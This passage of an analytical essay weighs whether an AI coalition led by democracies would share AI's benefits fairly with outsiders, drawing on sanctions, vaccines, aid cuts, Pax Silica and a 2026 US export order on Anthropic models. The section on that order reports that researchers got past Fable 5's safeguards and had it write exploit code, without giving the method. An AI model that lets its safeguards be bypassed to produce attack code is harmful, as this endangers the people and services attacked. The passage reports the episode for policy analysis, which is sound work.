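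Rodríguez and colleagues found no clear effect from UN sanctions but could not rule out a harmful one. They suggest that UN decisions may do less damage because they get more public scrutiny and the target country takes part in the UN. That would support the case for giving outsiders a hearing. American sanctions seemed to do more harm than European ones, possibly because banks around the world rely on the dollar. The coalition's members would have a similar hold over other countries through their control of the best chips.

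Democracies can also do harm by suspending aid to a government they want to punish. Researchers who studied three decades of such suspensions found that those lasting five years or more could undo 64% of a poor country's progress in reducing maternal deaths and 26% of its progress in reducing deaths among children under five (Stanford University, 2025).

We can't use these figures to compare democracies with autocracies. Rodríguez and colleagues studied American, European and UN sanctions because they expected those to have large effects. Their study doesn't cover China's restrictions on Australian wine and barley in 2020 or Russia's cuts to Europe's gas supply in 2022. The United States has had more opportunity to do this kind of harm because so much of the world depends on its currency. An autocracy with the same power might use it more cruelly.

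### Vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are a closer comparison for the benefits of AI. Companies in a few countries had a new technology that everyone needed, and supplies were short at first. COVAX, an international scheme, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, while the World Health Organization set a target of 40% in every country.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated what the vaccines had achieved by 8 December 2021, using a model of how the virus spread in 185 countries and territories, excluding China.

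| Countries, by income | People fully vaccinated | Deaths prevented | Further deaths the 40% target would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 8.0 million | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 4.2 million | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 7.4 million | 348,000 |
| Low | under 4% | 180,000 | 200,000 |

Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year, more than half of them outside high-income countries. If every country had met the target of vaccinating 40% of its population, the vaccines would have prevented about 599,000 more deaths. That is an increase of only 3% worldwide, but it would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented in the poorest countries. People outside the countries that controlled the vaccines benefited greatly, even though those countries put themselves first, but many still died because they could not get a dose.

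These estimates depend on a model of events that did not happen. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have spread in the same way without vaccines, but governments might have kept more restrictions in place, so the 19.8 million may be too high. Their model also gave poorer countries extra doses without taking any from richer ones. The 599,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths that meeting the target would have prevented, not of how many more people would have lived if rich countries had shared the doses they had.

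Rich governments were not responsible for the whole shortfall. Watson and colleagues also mention companies that broke contracts with COVAX, doses that arrived close to their expiry dates, and people who did not want the vaccine. But countries with plenty of doses vaccinated healthy young adults, and later children, while many nurses in poor countries were still waiting. An impartial trustee would probably have sent more of those doses to the nurses.

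Democracies differed in how they shared COVID-19 vaccines. The European Union exported more than a billion doses during 2021, many of them to other rich countries, while the United States kept most of its early supply and later became the largest donor. India, COVAX's main early source, stopped most exports for months when its own epidemic surged. China exported large numbers of vaccines earlier, but it sold most of them, and they were generally less effective than the best Western ones. Rich autocracies such as the United Arab Emirates also vaccinated their own people first. Because both democracies and autocracies favoured their own people, this record is weak support for the claim that democracies would be much more generous with AI.

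### Aid and its withdrawal

Democracies have a stronger record on HIV. President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, the American programme against the disease, in 2003. It has saved more than 26 million lives, according to an estimate in PBS News' *New report reveals consequences of Trump administration's HIV/AIDS funding cuts* (2026). That figure depends on assumptions about what would have happened without PEPFAR, but the treatment works and the programme paid for it on an enormous scale. Most of the money went to African countries, whose citizens could not vote in American elections. One of the first countries the programme prioritised was Vietnam, a communist state that had fought the United States a generation earlier.

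No autocracy has funded a comparable effort against HIV. Wealth explains part of the difference, since the United States can give large sums while giving a small share of its income. In 2023 it gave 0.24% of its national income in aid, compared with Norway's 1.09%. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, gave more than 1% in some years of the 2010s, though much of it went to a friendly government in Egypt.

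In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency. Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, predicted that this would lead to about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million). They studied 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 and found that death rates were 15% lower where USAID spent the most per person, after allowing for income, health spending and other differences. Their prediction assumed that the cuts would last and that the remaining programmes would end in 2026.

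Both steps could be wrong. Deaths from injuries, which aid should barely affect, did not vary with USAID spending, and this makes it more likely that the aid saved lives. But Cavalcanti and colleagues could not rule out other causes, and other governments might replace some of the money. *One year on from dismantling of USAID* (Kent, 2026) describes a later study of 93 countries that also covered cuts by other donors. That study estimated 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid kept falling at its recent pace, and 22.6 million if the cuts became much deeper. The gap comes largely from different assumptions about what governments will do.

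By late 2026 there was some evidence of what had actually happened, but no reliable count of the dead. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates that between 500,000 and 1 million people had died, based on the fall in American spending up to the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Cavalcanti and colleagues had predicted about 1.8 million deaths for the calendar year. Both numbers are estimates, and they cover different periods.

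The HIV figures are mixed. AIDS killed about 570,000 people in 2025, the fewest in more than 30 years, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). International funding for HIV fell by 18%, but total funding fell by only 6% because some countries spent more of their own money, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*. Rigby reported that the number of people on treatment still rose by 2.7%, compared with about 4% in a normal year, while testing fell by 22% in some of the worst-affected countries. With fewer tests, more infections may go unnoticed for now.

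Children seem to have done worse. Rigby and Nzilani (2026), in *Fewer children got US-backed HIV treatment after aid cuts, study finds*, report that about 77,000 fewer children received American-supported HIV treatment in the year to October 2025, a fall of around 14%. Some may have found treatment elsewhere. A Kenyan health advocate told the reporters that things were worst just after the United States ordered work to stop and improved partly because her government trained staff to fill the gaps.

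Some of the most alarming figures are hard to interpret. Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact* links the end of American water programmes around Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, to a rise in cholera deaths from 409 to 1,888 in a year. But rebels captured the city in January 2025, and war also spreads cholera. The effects of the cuts are also harder to measure because USAID's closure ended a system that collected health statistics around the world, as Andrew Natsios, who ran the agency under Bush, pointed out.

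Kent reports that an American official told CNN the old system had created dependency and waste. The rise in domestic spending partly supports this, since it shows that governments can do more than they did when foreigners paid. But UNAIDS says that many poor African countries relied on aid for more than 90% of their HIV programmes, and a government cannot replace that at a few weeks' notice. Dependency could have been reduced over several years without stopping anyone's treatment.

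Britain, Germany and Canada also cut aid, and Britain's Labour government did so to pay for defence. Total development aid from donor countries fell by 23% in 2025, the sharpest drop on record. China did not fill the gap. It promised the World Health Organization $500 million over five years, while USAID managed more than $35 billion in 2024.

The United States was much more generous than its main rival for two decades, then withdrew much of its help within months. People in Lagos could not vote against the cuts or sue to stop them. If an AI coalition shared medicines or models in the same way, one election in one member state could end the arrangement, unless a treaty or an independent fund made it harder to cancel.

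### What voters want

Voters could in theory make leaders treat foreigners well. "Universalism: Global Evidence" (2025), by Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries to measure how much they care about strangers. It asked them to divide an imaginary sum of money between a member of their own group and a stranger. On average, people gave more to the member of their own group, though how much more varied widely. Because the money was imaginary, we cannot assume that people would give real money or vote in the same way.

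Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch measured support for a worldwide limit on carbon emissions in "Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies" (2025). Polluters would pay for their emissions, and the money would fund a small basic income for everyone on earth. The main surveys covered 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported the policy, even though the researchers had told them that the average person in their own country would lose money.

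The researchers also used a method that let people express support without revealing their individual answer, and found no sign that they were merely trying to look generous. But supporting a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and few voters choose a government because of what it does for foreigners. Their governments cut aid despite these majorities. This suggests that many voters would accept a generous AI policy if leaders proposed it, but would not punish leaders who didn't.

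### People under rival governments

Voters' goodwill may not extend to an enemy. In "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war to Americans. Iran had attacked first, and the United States could either invade, losing 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A majority said they would approve if the president used the bomb, even when told it would kill 2 million civilians.

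Anyone who approved of the bomb on those numbers alone would have to set *w*, the weight from the medicine example, at 0.01 or less, counting a hundred Iranian civilians as no more than one American soldier. Some respondents may have thought that an invasion would also kill many Iranians, and people in an autocracy might well have answered the same way. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who expects American voters to protect Iranian civilians.

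The studies of harm and the studies of help also mostly cover different people. The civilians in Downes's wars lived in enemy states, and American sanctions fall most heavily on countries such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea. PEPFAR and USAID mainly helped people whose governments were friendly or neutral. So the lives saved in Uganda are not evidence that a coalition would share AI's benefits with people in Iran.

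Rival governments are sometimes to blame when help from democracies doesn't reach their people. In January 2021 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, banned imports of American and British COVID-19 vaccines. Two years later the European Union offered China free vaccines during a huge wave of infections, and Beijing said it had enough of its own. A person in Chengdu might also say that her own rulers have been the gravest danger to her family. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and her province, Sichuan, was among the worst affected.

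Democracies have occasionally given large-scale aid to the people of a rival state. During the Soviet famine of 1921 to 1923, the American Relief Administration, under Herbert Hoover, fed about 10 million people a day at its peak, although the United States did not recognise the Soviet government. Hoover insisted that his own staff control who received the food, so that officials could not keep it for their supporters, and Congress paid part of the cost. The Americans ended the work in 1923, after the Soviet government had resumed grain exports while some of its people still needed relief.

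## Who is in the coalition and who gets access to its AI

Wars, sanctions and aid are only indirect evidence of how a coalition would share AI. By late 2026 there was also some direct evidence. The United States had brought its partners into a supply-chain group called Pax Silica and had decided which foreigners could use the most capable American models.

### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. In June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also listed India, Argentina, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, several European countries and the European Union as members. It did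 not list Canada or Taiwan, although Taiwanese factories make almost all the leading AI chips. Both had guest status at the start, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They encourage joint work on chips, minerals, energy and frontier models, and agree that cooperation matters in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. But no clause obliges a member to supply chips or models, and the declaration creates no body to settle disputes. It also doesn't mention democracy, elections or human rights, so a government can sign it and keep using AI to monitor its critics.

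Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), aims to protect technologies whose theft would give hostile actors a military advantage, as well as the ports, power supplies and data networks that AI supply chains need. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. They say they act for the prosperity and independence of "our peoples", but make no promises to other peoples.

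Pax Silica mostly pursues supply chain management, just one of the six goals Amodei set for his coalition. Its shortcomings therefore do not prove that his coalition would fail, but it does show which partners the United States sought when it needed minerals, energy and money as well as chips.

### Members that are not democracies

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts to rate every country's political system. It calls a country an electoral autocracy if it holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic, and a closed autocracy if voters cannot choose the government in such elections at all. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Neither index gives a good rating to these five members of Pax Silica:

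| Country | V-Dem | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|
| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
| Kazakhstan | Electoral autocracy | Not Free |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Not Free |

All of them except Kazakhstan signed the San Francisco Declaration. By V-Dem's count, four of its ten signatories are autocracies. About 70% of people in the signatory countries live in one of those four, but because India is so large, the share falls to about 3% without it. India's rating is the most disputed. Its government rejects it, and in 2024 the ruling party lost its majority in an election and had to govern with partners.

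Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it a "coalition of capabilities", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). When the Emirates joined, Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri said that membership gave the country technology that many others lack. Its rulers could use that technology against dissidents. Nigeria has contested elections but was not on the June list.

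Amodei's plan allows such members if they meet its standards, so their presence alone is not an argument against it. The problem with Pax Silica is that it has no such standards. But any coalition that insisted on them might lose the members whose energy and money it needed most.

### If the leading member stops qualifying

In its 2026 report, V-Dem classed the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years, and moved it from 20th to 51st place on its liberal democracy index. Freedom House still rated the United States Free in 2026, but lowered its score by three points to 81. It scored Japan, Germany and Australia above 90, and gave China a 9.

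In V-Dem's terms, an electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also protects individual rights and has courts and a legislature that can restrain the government. Supporters of the coalition rely heavily on those restraints when they argue that democracies can be trusted with advanced AI. A country can therefore lose much of what makes it a safe holder of AI and still be an electoral democracy.

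Experts' ratings can be wrong. In "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a worldwide decline in measures that need no expert judgment, such as how often rulers lose elections. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. But their data ended before 2025, so we can't use it to check V-Dem's ratings of the United States since then. American courts have also continued to rule against President Donald Trump, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of his tariffs.

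If V-Dem is right and the decline continues, people in Lagos could still prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, because the gap between 81 and 9 is very large. But they would have less reason to accept an American lead with no end date, since its safety would depend on who won the next few elections.

The other members would find it very hard to expel the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Without the United States, the coalition would lose the lead that was its reason for existing. Allies have some leverage through Dutch chipmaking machines, but using it would slow their own AI as well.

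The European Union has had a similar problem with much smaller members. It can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of democratic values, but only if all the other governments agree that a breach has happened. When it began proceedings against Poland and Hungary, each promised to protect the other, and neither lost its vote. An AI coalition would need a rule that two allied members could not block, and it would have to agree on that rule before any member committed a breach. The difficulty of punishing members counts against the idea of a coalition, because the hardest member to punish would be the one the coalition depended on most.

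### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer so that its users can find and repair software flaws.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that both models were now subject to export controls everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it, according to an Axios report cited in Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The controls applied to citizens of democracies such as India as well as to citizens of China, and they covered foreign employees at Anthropic's own office.

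The order did not bar Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had seen a report from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The White House said Anthropic had been too slow to fix the problem, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Trumps stopp av Anthropic chockar hela branschen*.

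Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. When it repeated the test, much weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same piece of attack code. If this is right, the order kept British hospitals from using Fable 5 without denying Chinese hackers any new capability. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it has not shown that an outside body repeated the comparison.

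### The case for acting quickly

Officials had reasons to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Anyone who bypassed all of them might be able to break into hospitals and power stations. On the first day, nobody in government could be sure how many of the safeguards the Amazon method could bypass. If a broad method had been spreading, waiting a week for a full investigation could have done great harm, while going without one new model for a few weeks did little harm.

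A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. The criticism has some merit, since Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons and has asked for strict controls on chips. Anthropic also accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to use a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

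There is a good security case for a short pause, but it does less to explain why the government used nationality to decide who had to stop. The Amazon method would have worked equally well for criminals in Ohio and Osaka. Nationality would matter more if the main danger were foreign spies. The Trump administration did cite the risk that Chinese and Russian military or intelligence agencies could misuse advanced models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), but that risk does not explain a ban on the Japanese or British governments.

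Some observers suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. No published evidence shows that the June order was a punishment, but the government could have reduced the suspicion by publishing the order and its reasons.

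### What lawyers made of it

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. Here it appears to have used the same power against every foreigner, which was unprecedented.

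*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm also points out that such an order is hard to obey. A company may have built a model into its sales software or programming tools, so a foreign employee could use it without logging in to Claude. American law can treat that as an export even if the employee is in Chicago.

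Neither analysis identifies a way for an ally to object before the order took effect. The British Parliament could debate the order, but the decision belonged to an American department acting under American law. Britain had been in the same position in 1946, when the McMahon Act cut it off from atomic secrets.

### How allies reacted

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain, were in the same position. The British government's AI Security Institute had even helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

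Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on others for AI can be disconnected overnight. A spokesman for the European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

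European researchers disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, wanted governments to invest together in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing, as they once did in Airbus. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe could not build a competitor to Fable 5. He suggested that it secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and back those contracts with trade threats. This would give allies some of the leverage that a coalition has so far not given them, but it would be of little use to Nigeria, which has less to threaten with.

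Despite their anger, allies did not turn away from Washington. The order was still in force when Amodei and Hassabis argued for an American-led coalition at the G7 on 17 June, yet Canada was receptive, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The meeting produced no binding commitments. The European Union signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), although EU citizens were still locked out of Fable 5. EU leaders may have concluded that they would have more influence inside the group than outside it, or that they had no better option.

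### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners and some of its American ones.

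Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He wrote on X that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

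The settlement made no formal provision for other countries' interests. Users in London got Fable 5 back, but Britain gained no right to a warning or a hearing if the US government switched it off again.

One government issued the order, so it is better evidence against acting alone than against a coalition. Under Amodei's plan, members would follow compatible rules on cyber risks and might have had a common procedure for handling the Amazon report. But Britain, Japan and Australia already belonged to Pax Silica, and membership did not help them. A coalition would prevent a repeat only if its rules bound the United States. Even then, the rules might protect Britain without helping Nigeria.

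### Who gets the most dangerous functions

AI companies also choose who can use their most dangerous models. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to partners that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All the named launch partners were based in the United States. A person in Lagos would benefit from any repairs to software she used, but the partners would decide whether to use the model to check software written for Nigerian banks.

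At the G7, French President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the French feared leaving allies unable to defend their water, energy and health networks as much as they feared the model's use in attacks.

OpenAI has also restricted access to its models. At the government's request, it first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, according to Axios's "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools". Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so at least one foreign government body saw what the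 model could do.

Companies keep these groups small because each added organisation makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 150, it is about 78%. Extra partners find more flaws, but a leak would endanger everyone, including people in poor countries whose hospitals are least able to cope with a cyberattack.

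This is a strong argument for a short list, but it doesn't determine who should be on it. Fifty partners from ten countries would be no more likely to leak than fifty from one, as long as the company could vet them equally well. Vetting a company in Tehran may be difficult, but vetting a French water utility should not be.

A private company made the choices in April, so nobody had to consult foreigners about them. A coalition could improve on this by agreeing on how to choose partners, so the episode is mostly an argument against letting one company or one government decide. Even then, people in rival states would probably get only the repairs.

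### Access for people outside both blocs

People in Nigeria can usually subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT, as long as the US government allows it, but people in China cannot legally do so because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services there. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. It cites national security, since Chinese law can oblige companies to share data with the government. In Iran, American sanctions are a further obstacle.

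Chinese developers have often released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that a Nigerian hospital already has. In Pettit's terms, the hospital is free of one kind of domination, because its access does not depend on anyone's continued goodwill. But it still needs chips and electricity to run the model, and the model may avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors.

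Anthropic objects that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. It cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this objection because it loses customers to free Chinese models, but the objection is still valid, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public.

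People outside the blocs also cannot count on getting open-weight models forever. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, told European governments not to rely on commercial companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

To run a model of their own, people also need chips. The United States has banned sales of the best ones to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese buyers case by case. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries' data centres. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models this way in Southeast Asia, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to stop such rentals. The bill had not passed the Senate by May, but in November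 the administration restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a regulation that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the regulation.

| A person in | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models | Advanced American chips |
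|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | On sale, but Washington can cut them off | Free to download | Mainly a matter of money and electricity |
| Almaty, Kazakhstan | On sale, but Washington can cut them off | Free to download | The seller needs an American licence |
| Chengdu | Leading companies do not sell there | Free to download, along with other Chinese models | No sales of the best; some older ones case by case |
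| Tehran | Companies do not serve Iran | Free to download | No legal sales |

The security case for restricting chips is stronger than it was for the June order. A buyer can use chips for anything, including training military models, and the seller cannot take them back. Few other restrictions would slow a rival's military AI as much. Supporters can also point out that people in Chengdu still have capable Chinese models, so the controls have not left them without AI.

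Chip controls work only because the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan cooperate with the United States. These controls are the part of the coalition that already exists. Any harm they do to a hospital in Chengdu therefore counts against the idea of a coalition, and we cannot blame it on one government acting alone.

### What an impartial steward would have done

An impartial steward could have paused Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have paused the model for Americans too. If the danger came from the Amazon method, everyone who could use the method posed the same danger. Anthropic treated people more equally than the order did, because it switched Fable 5 off for every customer, but it did so only because it could not tell them apart.

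The steward would also have given its reasons. It could have said publicly, without giving details, that someone had found a way past the safeguards, and shown the method in confidence to a few testing institutes in different countries. The institutes could have checked within days whether other models could do the same thing. Amazon and Anthropic already knew the method, and the British institute had spent weeks attacking the same safeguards, which should ease any fear officials might have of a leak.

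When restoring Mythos 5, the steward would have started with the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. That could have put a power company in Lagos ahead of an American retailer. If the Nigerian company could not keep the model safe, the steward could have asked a trusted partner to check the company's software on its behalf. The order would have lapsed after, say, two weeks unless a reviewer outside the American government renewed it, in line with the duty to account to someone independent.

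The steward would probably have kept the bans on the best chips and Mythos 5 for people in Chengdu, since their government could take either for its army. It might have treated rented computing power differently, because a company that rents out chips in Singapore can see who its customer is, limit how much the customer uses and cut off the service if a hospital's account starts training a weapons model. It can do none of this once the chips are in China. A steward that wanted to help the hospital without arming the government would therefore have restricted large training runs in foreign data centres but let the hospital rent enough computing power to read its scans.

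## Whether outsiders could authorise or contest the coalition

Even a steward that had handled the June order perfectly would have made decisions for people in Lagos and Chengdu who had never authorised it to do so. A supporter of the coalition could reply that this hardly matters if the decisions are good, since someone whose daughter recovers thanks to a new medicine is unlikely to ask who authorised its discovery.

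In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2008) explains why good decisions may not be enough to justify political power. A liberal justification requires that everyone subject to the power could in principle accept it as free and equal people, and an enlightened autocrat's laws might meet that standard. A democratic justification also requires that those people have a real opportunity to take part in the decisions. A coalition that treated people in Chengdu fairly but never consulted them would meet only the liberal standard.

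Supporters of the coalition can't easily dismiss the second test, because they object to China's government partly for ruling without consent. That government can point to good results too, since hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped poverty under it.

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that research on governing AI has mostly focused on results. They think it is far from certain that the people AI affects will have a say in the rules, because multinational companies and private standards bodies play such a large part in writing them.

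### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced?

The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin found in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle reaches much further than it first appears to.

Suppose the coalition votes on whether to give Nigerians free use of a medical model. If only people affected by the actual outcome have a claim to vote, Nigerians have one only if the coalition votes yes, because a no vote leaves their lives as they were. We would then need to know the result before deciding who could vote. Goodin concluded that the principle of giving affected people a vote must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which could be almost everybody on earth.

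*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can no longer tell us where to draw a democracy's boundaries. It also questions whether votes should count equally if people get them because of their interests. A woman in Tehran whose water supply is at risk has more at stake than a man in Ohio who might pay slightly more for a chatbot.

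Goodin later suggested a more limited version in an essay in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). Foreigners might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal states divide powers between levels of government. A person in Lagos could then vote on the coalition's export rules but not on how Americans run their schools.

Abizadeh relies on the narrower principle that a state must justify its power democratically to everyone it coerces, and he applies it to borders. A guard who turns back a foreigner uses the state's force against her, so the state owes her a say in its border policy. He also counts threats as coercion, even if the state never carries them out.

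The political philosopher David Miller disagrees, and distinguishes coercion from prevention in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*. If I lock my kitchen, I prevent you from cooking there, but I don't force you to do anything in particular, and you don't get a vote on the lock. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that states owe democratic justification only to people who are subject to their coercion involuntarily and indefinitely.

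The principles would treat the coalition's decisions differently:

| Decision | Does it affect outsiders? | Does it coerce them? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a medical discovery secret | Yes | No |
| Refusing to sell chips to a hospital in Chengdu | Yes | Miller would probably say no, while Abizadeh might say yes if force backs the ban |
| Shutting out Kazakhstan unless it leaves China's framework | Yes | Disputed, as with other conditional offers |
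| Punishing a Malaysian company for reselling chips to China | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling a Chinese data centre | Yes | Yes |

The coercion principle is easier to apply, but it would give outsiders no say over a secret cure that could save their lives. It also includes more people than it seems to. American export rules already cover some chips that foreign factories make with American tools, so a manager at such a factory in Taiwan must obey an American law she cannot vote on. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best account of who is subject to a law, and suggest treating the coercion principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

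The gap between them would shrink further if the coalition became as powerful as its supporters hope, because governments would adjust their policies to a bloc that could disarm them, even if it never threatened anyone.

It is hard to see how the world could vote on the coalition. By V-Dem's recent counts, a little more than a quarter of the world's people live in democracies, though the share would be nearly half if V-Dem counted India as one. Even a coalition of every democracy would therefore represent a minority of humanity, and most other people could not vote freely on whether to accept it.

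### A standard that does not require world democracy

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a standard that bodies such as the World Trade Organization could meet without a world election. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject the idea that every state must consent, because that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. They ask instead whether an institution meets five conditions:

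1. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, perhaps by renewing its treaty from time to time.
2. It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
3. No other feasible institution would bring significantly greater benefits.
4. It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
5. It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, and lets them challenge its goals and the choice of people it answers to.

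They allow exceptions, for instance when the alternatives are terrible and the institution is able and willing to correct its faults. But they insist the consent of democracies is not enough, since elected governments tend to neglect foreigners. They also doubt that weak states consent freely when they cannot afford to stay out, as with the World Trade Organization. The same doubt would apply to a poor democracy that joined the AI coalition because its hospitals needed the models.

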